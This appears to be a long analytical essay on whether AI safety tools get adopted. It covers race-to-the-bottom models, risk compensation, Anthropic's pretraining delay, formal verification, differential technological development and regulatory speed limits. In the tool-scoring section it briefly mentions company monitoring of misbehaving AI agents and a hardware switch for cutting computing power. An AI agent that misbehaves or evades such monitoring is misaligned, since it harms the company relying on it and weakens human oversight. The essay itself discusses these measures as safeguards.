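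The same burden from a safety tool does more harm in a close race. A company with no rivals loses a month of sales if the tool delays it by a month, but a company that is three weeks ahead could lose its lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

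Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it expects to lose ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

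The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

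*Chance of a disaster*

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams will probably lose, so it has less to fear from winning with an unsafe AI. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

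Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Publishing the results of AI capability tests could therefore add to the danger, because rivals learn how close they are. The extra harm is probably small, though, because companies already advertise their models' abilities.

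These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e. The model also assumes a single launch that decides everything, while real developers release a new AI system every few months and can lose customers over a bad one. Even in the model, a race isn't always dangerous, since two teams that don't know their own strength take full precautions.

### Why safety might spread easily

Optimists argue that a handful of AI companies can protect a billion users by changing their own systems, much as browser makers did with post-quantum keys. These companies also need their products to be reliable, because a business won't let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent sometimes deletes them.

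Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can even raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can copy safety techniques once someone publishes them, and good practices attract staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

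Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for it. He also concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that leading the field speeds up AI even as it makes the Race to the Top work better. The spread of safety frameworks gives his account some support, although leading developers later retreated from their promises to pause. Companies therefore seem to copy one another's safety practices less reliably when those practices require larger sacrifices.

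Protecting a billion users also doesn't help much against a harm that needs only one unprotected model. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful for making pandemic pathogens. Safety against that danger is close to a weakest-link problem, because careful companies can't make up for one that releases an equally capable model for anyone to modify.

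### What a proof costs

AI may also make protection cheaper. Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and looks for failures. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as never crashing, for every input the proof covers. Until recently, this was extremely expensive. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

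Language models are suited to writing proofs that software is correct because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the model has to try again. He predicted that proofs would become vastly cheaper and that people would therefore verify much more software.

Within a year, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the project, about 5,000 times as many as seL4 needed.

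These proofs establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof did. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification says, whereas the new proofs show mainly that programs don't crash or misuse memory, so a library that passes could still give wrong answers. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Few phones or desktop computers use such chips.

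Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound, because a proof that a payment program never crashes doesn't establish that the program charges the right customer.

Verified code also has to reach users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three main reasons why verification has been rare: high costs, missing tools (especially for old languages such as COBOL), and the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code. AI mainly helps with the first two. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws is similar to the adoption problem.

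Cheaper protection can increase underadoption, because a fall in price makes more protection worthwhile immediately, while adoption may take years to catch up. Suppose proving a piece of software correct would save society $500,000. If the proof costs $4 million, it isn't worth buying. If the price then falls to $50,000 and still nobody buys it, society misses out on a net gain of $450,000.

### Safety that sells

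Nielsen takes a position between these two. He thinks markets will supply the kinds of safety that help a product sell, and that this work also speeds up dangerous capabilities. Customers want a chatbot that understands them and does as they ask. Developers who build one sell more, and the money and attention help them build more powerful systems.

Nielsen worries more about the power an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give its users than about an ASI that disobeys people. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An obedient system would comply, so only a safeguard against dangerous requests would help. Nielsen expects such safeguards to be unstable because people disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, armies are unlikely to accept a censored system, and the techniques that make one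 model safe can also make it cheaper for a developer to build a less safe one.

He thinks the best reply is that society has other defences. Police can watch for cults, and governments can control the equipment needed to make a virus. He accepts that societies have overcome the early problems of thousands of technologies in this way, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. He is less sure it will work if AI's abilities jump faster than institutions can adapt.

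The acceleration argument doesn't show that commercial safety work is harmful overall, because that depends on how much protection the work adds. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI would arrive in ten years and pose a 1 percent risk each year for the next ten, or about 10 percent in total. A safety technique that brings the AI forward by a year adds an eleventh year of danger before the same end date. If the technique also cuts the annual risk by a quarter, the total falls to about 8 percent. If it cuts the annual risk by only a twentieth, the total rises to about 10.5 percent. The technique has to cut the annual risk by at least 9 percent to offset the extra year.

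### When companies adjust their own spending

According to an argument from 2026, outside funders of safety work face a different problem. A company may spend less on something that a charity gives it free, so the value of the funding depends on how much safety there is after companies have adjusted their own spending.

In the earlier example of shared effort, this effect is complete. The firm stops adding effort once the probability of failure falls to 1 percent, which takes 4.6 units. If a charity contributes 2 units, the firm cuts its own effort to 2.6 and the probability stays at 1 percent. The contribution saves the firm money but doesn't make anyone safer. The charity would have to contribute more than 4.6 units to improve safety.

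The effect is weaker in practice, partly because outside researchers may have ideas that a company's staff wouldn't. It also disappears for work that no company would have paid for. Developers would probably soon have improved chatbot reliability without a charity's help, but they probably wouldn't have developed safeguards for freely downloadable models. This leads to much the same priorities as Nielsen's argument, but for a different reason. Charitable money spent on commercially useful safety work may be wasted even if the work doesn't speed up AI.

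A harsher version of the argument holds that preventing small, visible failures can be counterproductive, because such failures prompt companies and governments to take safety seriously. This assumes that failures do lead to more investment in safety. Most US counties didn't spend significantly more on preparedness after a disaster, so a string of minor AI accidents might hurt people without changing much.

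### Safer brakes, faster drivers

Even a widely used safety tool can do less good than expected if people respond to it by taking more risks, an effect called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers who felt better protected drove more dangerously, and that the extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

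Later studies found that the effect varies. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of seat belt laws found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others. But in a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them.

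One likely explanation is that a driver can feel good brakes working and use them to brake later, whereas a seat belt doesn't help anyone arrive sooner. An AI developer is more like the taxi driver, because it knows how well its safeguards perform and can profit from them by releasing a more capable model. It also bears only part of the extra risk.

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues modelled how developers divide their effort between safety and performance. In their model, better performance makes a system more dangerous if it fails. When safety takes less effort, a developer can make its system safer or put the saved effort into performance. Rivals then have to respond, and under some conditions everyone ends up at greater risk.

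Suppose a company's model has a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a new filter would halve that risk for any model. The resulting risk depends on which model the company then releases.

| Model released with the new filter | Risk without the filter | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 1% | 0.5% |
| A somewhat more capable one | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| A much more capable one | 2% | 1% |
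| An extremely capable one | 3% | 1.5% |

The filter increases overall risk only if the company more than doubles the underlying danger. A company with a fixed rule to accept no more than 1 percent risk might add enough danger to cancel the filter's whole benefit without breaking the rule. The public would then get a more capable model at the same risk, which may be worth having but isn't what people usually expect from a safety tool.

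Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among AI developers. Something like it may already have happened in 2025, when several companies added biological safeguards to models they might otherwise have held back.

### Six weeks

Anthropic has provided an unusual test of how much a leading developer will give up for safety. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. According to the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

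He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. This seems to contradict the race model, in which a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions.

The delay does much less to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and that includes most of the work that leads to more capable AI.

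Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A rule like this has a larger effect because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same forecasts, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

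The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't cover every benefit the six weeks might bring. Better security could stop a thief from copying the model, and better alignment could prevent an accident, even if the model arrived on almost the same date. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much it will improve either one.

Outsiders also can't be sure how much Anthropic loses from the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be a serious risk for the company because an employee might expose it.

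Even if the delay is as costly as Amodei says, it shows only what one company would do once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He rejects stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would also bind his competitors, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Lifland thinks even the proposed law would be far too weak, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

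### Scoring the tools

Whether a tool spreads probably depends on who pays for it, who benefits, whether anyone notices when it is missing, and how many others have to adopt it. The table's scores for seven tools are judgments, and some would change if a law or a large customer required the tool.

| Tool | Who pays | Who benefits | Who notices if it's missing? | Who has to adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
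| Training on human feedback | Developer | Mostly its customers | Customers, within minutes | Each developer, for its own benefit |
| Monitoring a developer's own agents | Developer | The developer, then outsiders | Staff, after an incident | Each developer, for its own benefit |
| Biological filters | Developer, and biologists it blocks | Everyone | Testers, or the public after an attack | Every developer of a capable enough model |
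| Invisible image watermarks | Image company | People whom a fake might fool | Anyone with a detector | Most image generators, and websites that check |
| Proofs for software libraries | AI company or software maintainer | Everyone who relies on the software | Almost nobody | One team to write them, then many manufacturers |
| Outside tests before release | Developer or government | Everyone, if somebody acts on the result | Readers of the developer's reports | Every leading developer |
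| Delays in training | Developer | Everyone, perhaps including its rivals | Mostly the company's own staff | All the leading developers, to have much effect |

Training on human feedback has every advantage for adoption and is already nearly universal. Monitoring a company's own agents should also be widely adopted, because a misbehaving agent threatens the company first and no rival has to cooperate. Delays in training look the least likely to be adopted, since the company that delays bears the loss, rivals may gain, and one company's delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

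The adoption of biological filters is harder to predict. Only a few companies need to act at present, which is why the filters could spread so quickly. But that number is likely to grow as cheaper models reach the same abilities, and some of the additional developers may have no reputation to protect. By contrast, the number of necessary adopters was fixed for seat belts and falling for CFCs.

The view that safety spreads where it helps sales fits the present evidence better than either extreme does. It explains why human feedback succeeded and why visible labels on images are scarce, but it doesn't explain biological filters or why a company would give up six weeks in a close race.

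### What would separate the answers

The three views predict different behaviour over the next few years.

| Event | If safety loses the race | If safety spreads easily | If only safety that sells spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters become very cheap | Lagging developers still leave them out | Lagging developers soon install them | They install only what customers ask for |
| A rival closes the gap | Leaders cut tests and delays | Leaders keep both | Leaders cut whatever customers can't see |
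| One company announces a costly delay | Rivals use the time to catch up | Rivals match it | Rivals match it only if customers or recruits reward them |

Researchers could check the first of these soon, because Anthropic's filters are already cheap to run. If the developers whose models answered nearly every virology question have access to similar techniques, and their models still answer those questions in a year or two, cost was probably not the obstacle. If the models' answers change only where a law requires it, the optimists will have less evidence for their view.

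A falling rate of dangerous answers wouldn't rule out risk compensation, because the models might also have become much more capable. Researchers would need to estimate the danger that remains with safeguards in place and track it from one model to the next. If that danger falls as safeguards improve, developers are keeping at least some of the added safety, but if it stays just under each company's own limit, they are using the better safeguards to offset the risks of more capable models.

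Crowding out would show up in companies' safety budgets. If a charity began to pay for one kind of safety research and not another, researchers could compare what companies spent on each before and after. Almost no developer publishes these figures, so a charity can't yet tell whether its money adds to a company's safety work or replaces it.

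## What does this imply for differential technological development?

Differential technological development (DTD) aims to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but inventing a protection earlier helps only if people also use it earlier, and they may not. New American cars had seat belts for 17 years before the first state required adults to wear them, and during that time most drivers didn't. DTD's supporters have focused on which technologies should come first, so the strategy needs adjusting where adoption is harder than invention.

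### From nanobots to air filters

In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom doubted that bans would stop a technology that could make a lot of money, because somebody would probably develop it whatever governments did. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He therefore proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, countries would deploy defences against nanobots before many independent powers could build nanobots.

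Bostrom's version of DTD includes deployment, so in principle it covers adoption. But for biotechnology he recommends research into vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors without explaining who would buy the gear or install the sensors. He does suggest stockpiling antidotes and rehearsing quarantines, but as separate measures.

In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues turned differential technological development (DTD) into a principle for research funders, regulators and companies. They say DTD requires the ability to foresee what technologies will do and to influence their relative timing. They don't list getting people to use protective technologies as a separate requirement, although they note that DTD can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

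Anders Sandberg, a co-author of Sandbrink's, addresses adoption more directly in a separate chapter. He thinks a protective technology should ideally have high "diffusability", meaning that it can become cheap, acceptable and available wherever people need it. He also points out that a good project needs only one willing funder, so if nine foundations wrongly reject it, a tenth can still pay for it. This helps with invention but not with adoption, because a hospital that wants air filters can't install them in other hospitals.

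Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a version of differential technological development called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants technologies that favour defenders without giving central authorities more power, since those authorities may also be a source of danger.

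A year later, in *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042. Most people do nothing at first, because air filters and ventilation are already widespread. Pocket devices test the air for the virus. Sixty percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and two months later the pandemic is over.

The happy ending in Buterin's story depends on how many people use the protective measures. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 3 others, air filters halve that to 1.5, and people who follow the routine pass on the virus 60 percent less often. If 60 percent of people follow it, each case leads to 0.96 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If only 30 percent do, each case leads to 1.23 and the outbreak grows. Without the filters, each case would lead to 1.92 new ones even if 60 percent followed the routine. Buterin doesn't explain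 who paid for the filters or why their owners kept them working between pandemics.

Buterin's commitment to decentralisation makes this harder to answer. Some of the fastest adoption on record came from central decisions, such as Britain's seat belt law and the browser makers' switch to post-quantum keys. He is wary of this kind of power and blames coercive Covid rules, including vaccine mandates, for a political backlash that may last decades. Air filters partly avoid the conflict because a building's owner can install them without asking the people inside to do anything, though the owner then pays for a benefit that goes mostly to visitors.

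### Multiplying by adoption

A rough formula brings adoption into the strategy:

share of risk removed ≈ chance that the tool exists in time × its effectiveness × its adoption when the threat arrives

If an existing tool is 90 percent effective and 20 percent of people use it, it removes 18 percent of the risk. If another is 50 percent effective and 80 percent use it, it removes 40 percent. A funder who looked only at laboratory results would back the first tool, even though it removes less risk.

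Adoption in this formula has to mean the share of total risk that users face, which can differ from the share of people who are users. If 80 percent of households have a smoke alarm but the other 20 percent account for half the total fire risk, the alarms cover only half the risk. Raising one factor can also lower another. A strict safeguard may be very effective but have few users because it is so strict.

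The formula fails for weakest-link threats, where one gap allows the whole harm. Suppose any of ten companies could release an AI model that helps people make a pandemic virus, and eight of them install a perfect safeguard. The formula gives 80 percent, but an attacker can use a model from one of the other two.

The table compares three ways protection can combine across ten organisations. It assumes that each organisation's protection holds or fails independently, and that its chance of holding is adoption times effectiveness.

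| Tool | Each protects only itself | One gap defeats everyone | One success protects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% effective, 20% use it | 18% | Almost 0% | 86% |
| 50% effective, 80% use it | 40% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 99% effective, 99% use it | 98% | 82% | Almost 100% |

*Share of risk removed*

Raising adoption from 20 to 80 percent achieves almost nothing against a weakest-link threat. A funder should either aim for nearly universal use or look for another place to stop the harm, such as the equipment an attacker would need to make the virus. For threats in the last column, a mediocre tool used by a few competent people may be enough. For example, astronomers with one good survey of the sky can warn the whole world about an asteroid.

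### Two years earlier, or half as fast again

Suppose 2 percent of potential users adopt a tool at release, and its use then follows an S-shaped logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 per year. After t years, the share using it is 1 / (1 + 49e^(−0.5t)).

If the threat arrives six years after the invention, 29 percent of potential users have the tool. Inventing it two years earlier raises that to 53 percent. Keeping the original date but increasing the rate to 0.75 raises it to 65 percent, and doing both gives 89 percent.

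This is an illustration and doesn't describe any real tool. The result depends heavily on when the threat arrives, as the table shows.

| Years from original invention date to threat | No change | Invented two years earlier | Rate raised to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 6 | 29% | 53% | 65% |
| 12 | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Inventing a protective tool earlier does more good than spreading it faster if the threat is less than four years away, because the gains from faster spread take time to build up. Beyond four years, faster spread does more good, but by twelve years neither matters much, since most people would have the tool anyway.

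The option with the larger effect may not add the most per dollar. If inventing the tool two years earlier cost $10 million and speeding up its spread cost $20 million, then in the six-year case earlier invention would add 2.4 percentage points per million dollars and faster spread would add 1.8.

A rate of 0.5 is also fast by historical standards. Greene and colleagues found a median of 0.16 across the technologies they studied. At that rate, only 5 percent of people would have the tool after six years. A two-year head start would raise this to 7 percent, and making the tool spread 50 percent faster would raise it to 8 percent. If protective tools spread like ordinary technologies and the threat is six years off, neither of these modest changes will protect most people in time. Protecting most people would take something that bypasses ordinary diffusion, such as a default setting or a law.

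### Ways to get tools into use

One way round slow diffusion is to favour tools that work without mass adoption. Monitoring a city's sewage can reveal an outbreak among people who don't know about the monitoring, whereas pocket testers need millions of buyers. But the warning helps only if health officials act on it. Sandberg suggests better screening of online DNA orders, so that suppliers catch requests for dangerous sequences. This is practical while buyers depend on a limited number of suppliers. As laboratories acquire benchtop machines that make DNA, those machines will need screening too, which will increase the number of necessary adopters.

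Building protection into a product spares users a decision they might never make, but it works best at the design stage. From the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. The locks were compulsory, yet the armed forces resented them and installation lagged for years. Sandberg adds that the military may deliberately have set the codes to all zeros. An invention that arrives before a product's design is settled therefore has an extra advantage that the timing example leaves out. This is a good argument for DTD in its original form, as long as the inventor also persuades the designers.

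Funders can also pay for installation and upkeep. Giving away bed nets worked, and paying open-source maintainers might clear some of the backlog of security flaws. Upkeep is easy to neglect because nothing visible happens when it stops. If 80 percent of organisations install a tool and a tenth of the remaining users stop using it each year, 43 percent will still have it after six years. Halving the dropout rate would raise that figure to 59 percent.

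Governments can require a protection by law or in the products they buy. Procurement spreads a protection furthest when a supplier finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same version than to maintain a special one for the government. It does much less when other customers can easily decline the protection, as the owners of .com names did when US agencies adopted DNSSEC.

Liability is an alternative to telling people exactly what to install. Buterin proposes making owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to install patches. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, modelled research on two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain, and found that liability after the event usually works better than restrictions beforehand. But a laboratory, like a small oil driller,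 can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

Developers can also give defenders a new capability before anyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do during the head start. In the timing example, three extra months would raise adoption from 29 to about 32 percent. Early access is more useful when a few well-staffed organisations can finish the work in that time, which open-source maintainers couldn't do.

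### Technology speed limits

In the timing example, delaying the threat by two years raises adoption from 29 to 53 percent, the same as inventing the tool two years earlier. A delay also gives more time to every other protective tool, including ones that funders overlooked. But a pause helps only to the extent that it delays the threat itself. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to adoption.

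Bostrom's doubts about bans don't rule this out. Nielsen compares an imperfect ban to the lock on a house, which won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. He thinks opposition to nuclear power has probably stopped or delayed certain nuclear technologies by making them expensive to develop, even without a law against them. Sandberg's history of bans suggests that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one body can both decide on a ban and enforce it. Training the most capable AI models does need large, visible facilities, but clearly many people want the technology.

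*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out what kind of slowdown a regulator should choose. Earlier economic work, including a paper by Acemoglu and Lensman, studied what society learns about a technology by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo also include what it learns by scaling the technology up. In their model, nobody knows at the outset whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, and its developer can raise its level but not lower it. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but it suffers less from the harm than society does or captures more of the gains.

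Koh and Sanguanmoo's main result is that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and moves the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the developer is free to choose. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the developer privately knows and however far the model lets its interests differ from society's.

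A small example shows why a cap is enough. Suppose that if a developer takes a further step, society would gain 10 if the technology is beneficial and lose 10 if it is harmful. Society should want the step only if the chance that the technology is beneficial exceeds 50 percent. A developer that would gain 10 but lose only 4 will go ahead at anything above 29 percent. If this developer stops below the cap, it must think the chance is 29 percent or less, so society would want it to stop too. The regulator therefore only has to prevent developers from going too fast, and doesn't need to find out why one has slowed down.

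They also prove that, if the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only one of these worst-case-optimal rules that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to back down may behave differently from the start.

The model has a single developer, so it leaves out the race between rivals. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and that the developer is always too eager. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. They don't treat their result as an argument for stopping now. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because scaling since then has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

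An extension of the model is closer to DTD because it allows a harmful technology to become beneficial over time, as safety research or new laws reduce the danger. Slowing down then allows more time for protection as well as for learning. But the extension takes the pace of improvement as given. If researchers produce good safety tools but developers don't use them, waiting will provide much less protection than the model implies.

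Enforcement can depend on adoption too. If Buterin were convinced that liability rules weren't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. One design would equip industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops the hardware from running unless three international bodies approve every week. The switch would barely affect developers until someone used it. But it is itself a protective technology, and it couldn't cut computing power by 90 percent if a fifth of that power came from hardware sold before the chips existed.

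### Shields, vaccines and doubtful cases

Favouring protective technologies requires recognising them, which is hard when even missile shields and vaccines can help an aggressor. Nielsen adds that a state could turn a vaccine into a weapon by denying it to some group. Opinions about which technologies to favour also change. In 2002, Bostrom thought superintelligent AI especially worth promoting because it could help control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligent AI as differential technological development, and he objects that such AI might help attackers more than defenders.

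Wide adoption resolves some of these cases. A vaccine could support an attack if only one country has it, but not once everyone has received it. Missile shields are a harder case, because each country may fear that its rival's shield works better. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, proposes looking for technologies that operate only when used for defence. Air filters come close, because they are hard to use as weapons.

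Nielsen recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess whether a line of work is protective. Reassessment becomes awkward once a funder has committed to a project, so a funder could pay in stages and ask for a new assessment before each one. This won't settle deep disagreements, but it should at least show when a technology's likely uses have changed.

### Fixing the wrong tool in place

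Pushing a protective technology into use early may entrench a poor one. The first technology to arrive can set standards and attract the users and investment that a better successor needs. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a conflict, which scholars have recognised since the 1970s, between the conditions that help society understand a technology's risks and those that help society control them. The conflict is weaker where people understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. This favours mandating protections early against a threat like quantum code-breaking, but being cautious about mandating AI safeguards that nobody yet knows how to test.

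The harm from entrenchment depends on whether people can replace the first tool. Suppose a threat is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years. A tool available now removes half the risk, and a better one, available in three years, will remove 90 percent.

| Policy | Share of ten-year risk removed |
|---|---|
| Install the first tool and keep it | 50% |
| Wait for the better tool | 63% |
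| Install the first tool, then replace it | 78% |

A mandate should therefore specify the result where possible, or require equipment that accepts updates. Early use can also improve a tool, and such a tool may never become good if everybody waits for a better version. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price to 11 percent of the original.

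### When the tool doesn't exist

For some risks, invention is still a bigger obstacle than adoption. Subsidies can't spread an HIV vaccine that nobody has made, and developers of freely downloadable models can't install a safeguard that reliably resists tampering if researchers haven't found one.

Doubling any of the formula's three factors doubles the risk removed, so whether to concentrate on invention depends on how much each factor can still grow. If a tool has a 10 percent chance of existing in time and 80 percent of people would use it, that chance can double but adoption can't. If the tool already exists and 10 percent of people use it, further research can raise only its effectiveness, and adoption has much more room to grow. A tool with a 10 percent chance of existing and 10 percent likely adoption would remove at most 1 percent of the risk, so it needs work on both invention and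 adoption.

Funders can also ask whether inventors would do the work without their money. Galasso and Luo studied medical devices that use radiation and found that a rise in the perceived risk spurred companies to develop technologies that reduced it. Visible accidents can therefore lead to inventions as well as rules. The case for funding invention is stronger for dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, since no accident has drawn companies to work on them.

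### The case for resilience

All of this assumes that funders know roughly which threat is coming. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), recommend a broader approach. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and say the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

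If organisations adopt AI slowly, defenders may have more time to prepare than the latest model's capabilities suggest. But attackers may be delayed less. A hospital has to approve a budget, retrain its staff and keep treating patients while it improves its security, whereas a small group of attackers has no institution to reform. Slow organisations could therefore leave society exposed for longer, even as they slow AI's wider effects. Reforming them is part of differential technological development, since faster approval processes in a thousand hospitals could improve security more than another security tool would.

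Resilience is most attractive when nobody can tell in advance which threats will do the most damage. If ten threats are expected to do equal damage, a specialised tool that prevents 60 percent of the damage from one prevents 6 percent of the total, while a general measure that prevents 10 percent of the damage from each prevents 10 percent. If one threat accounted for half the expected damage, the specialised tool for it would prevent 30 percent of the total and be the better choice. Backups of a hospital's records are a general measure because they help after a cyberattack, a fire or a faulty update.

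Resilience can't help with a catastrophe that nobody survives, so it doesn't replace prevention for the most extreme risks. Resilience measures are also underadopted, as the unfilled respirator stockpile showed. They are most likely to last when people value them in ordinary years, like the cyclone shelters that serve as schools. Cleaner indoor air may also last, because people who catch fewer colds at work have a reason to keep the filters running before a pandemic.
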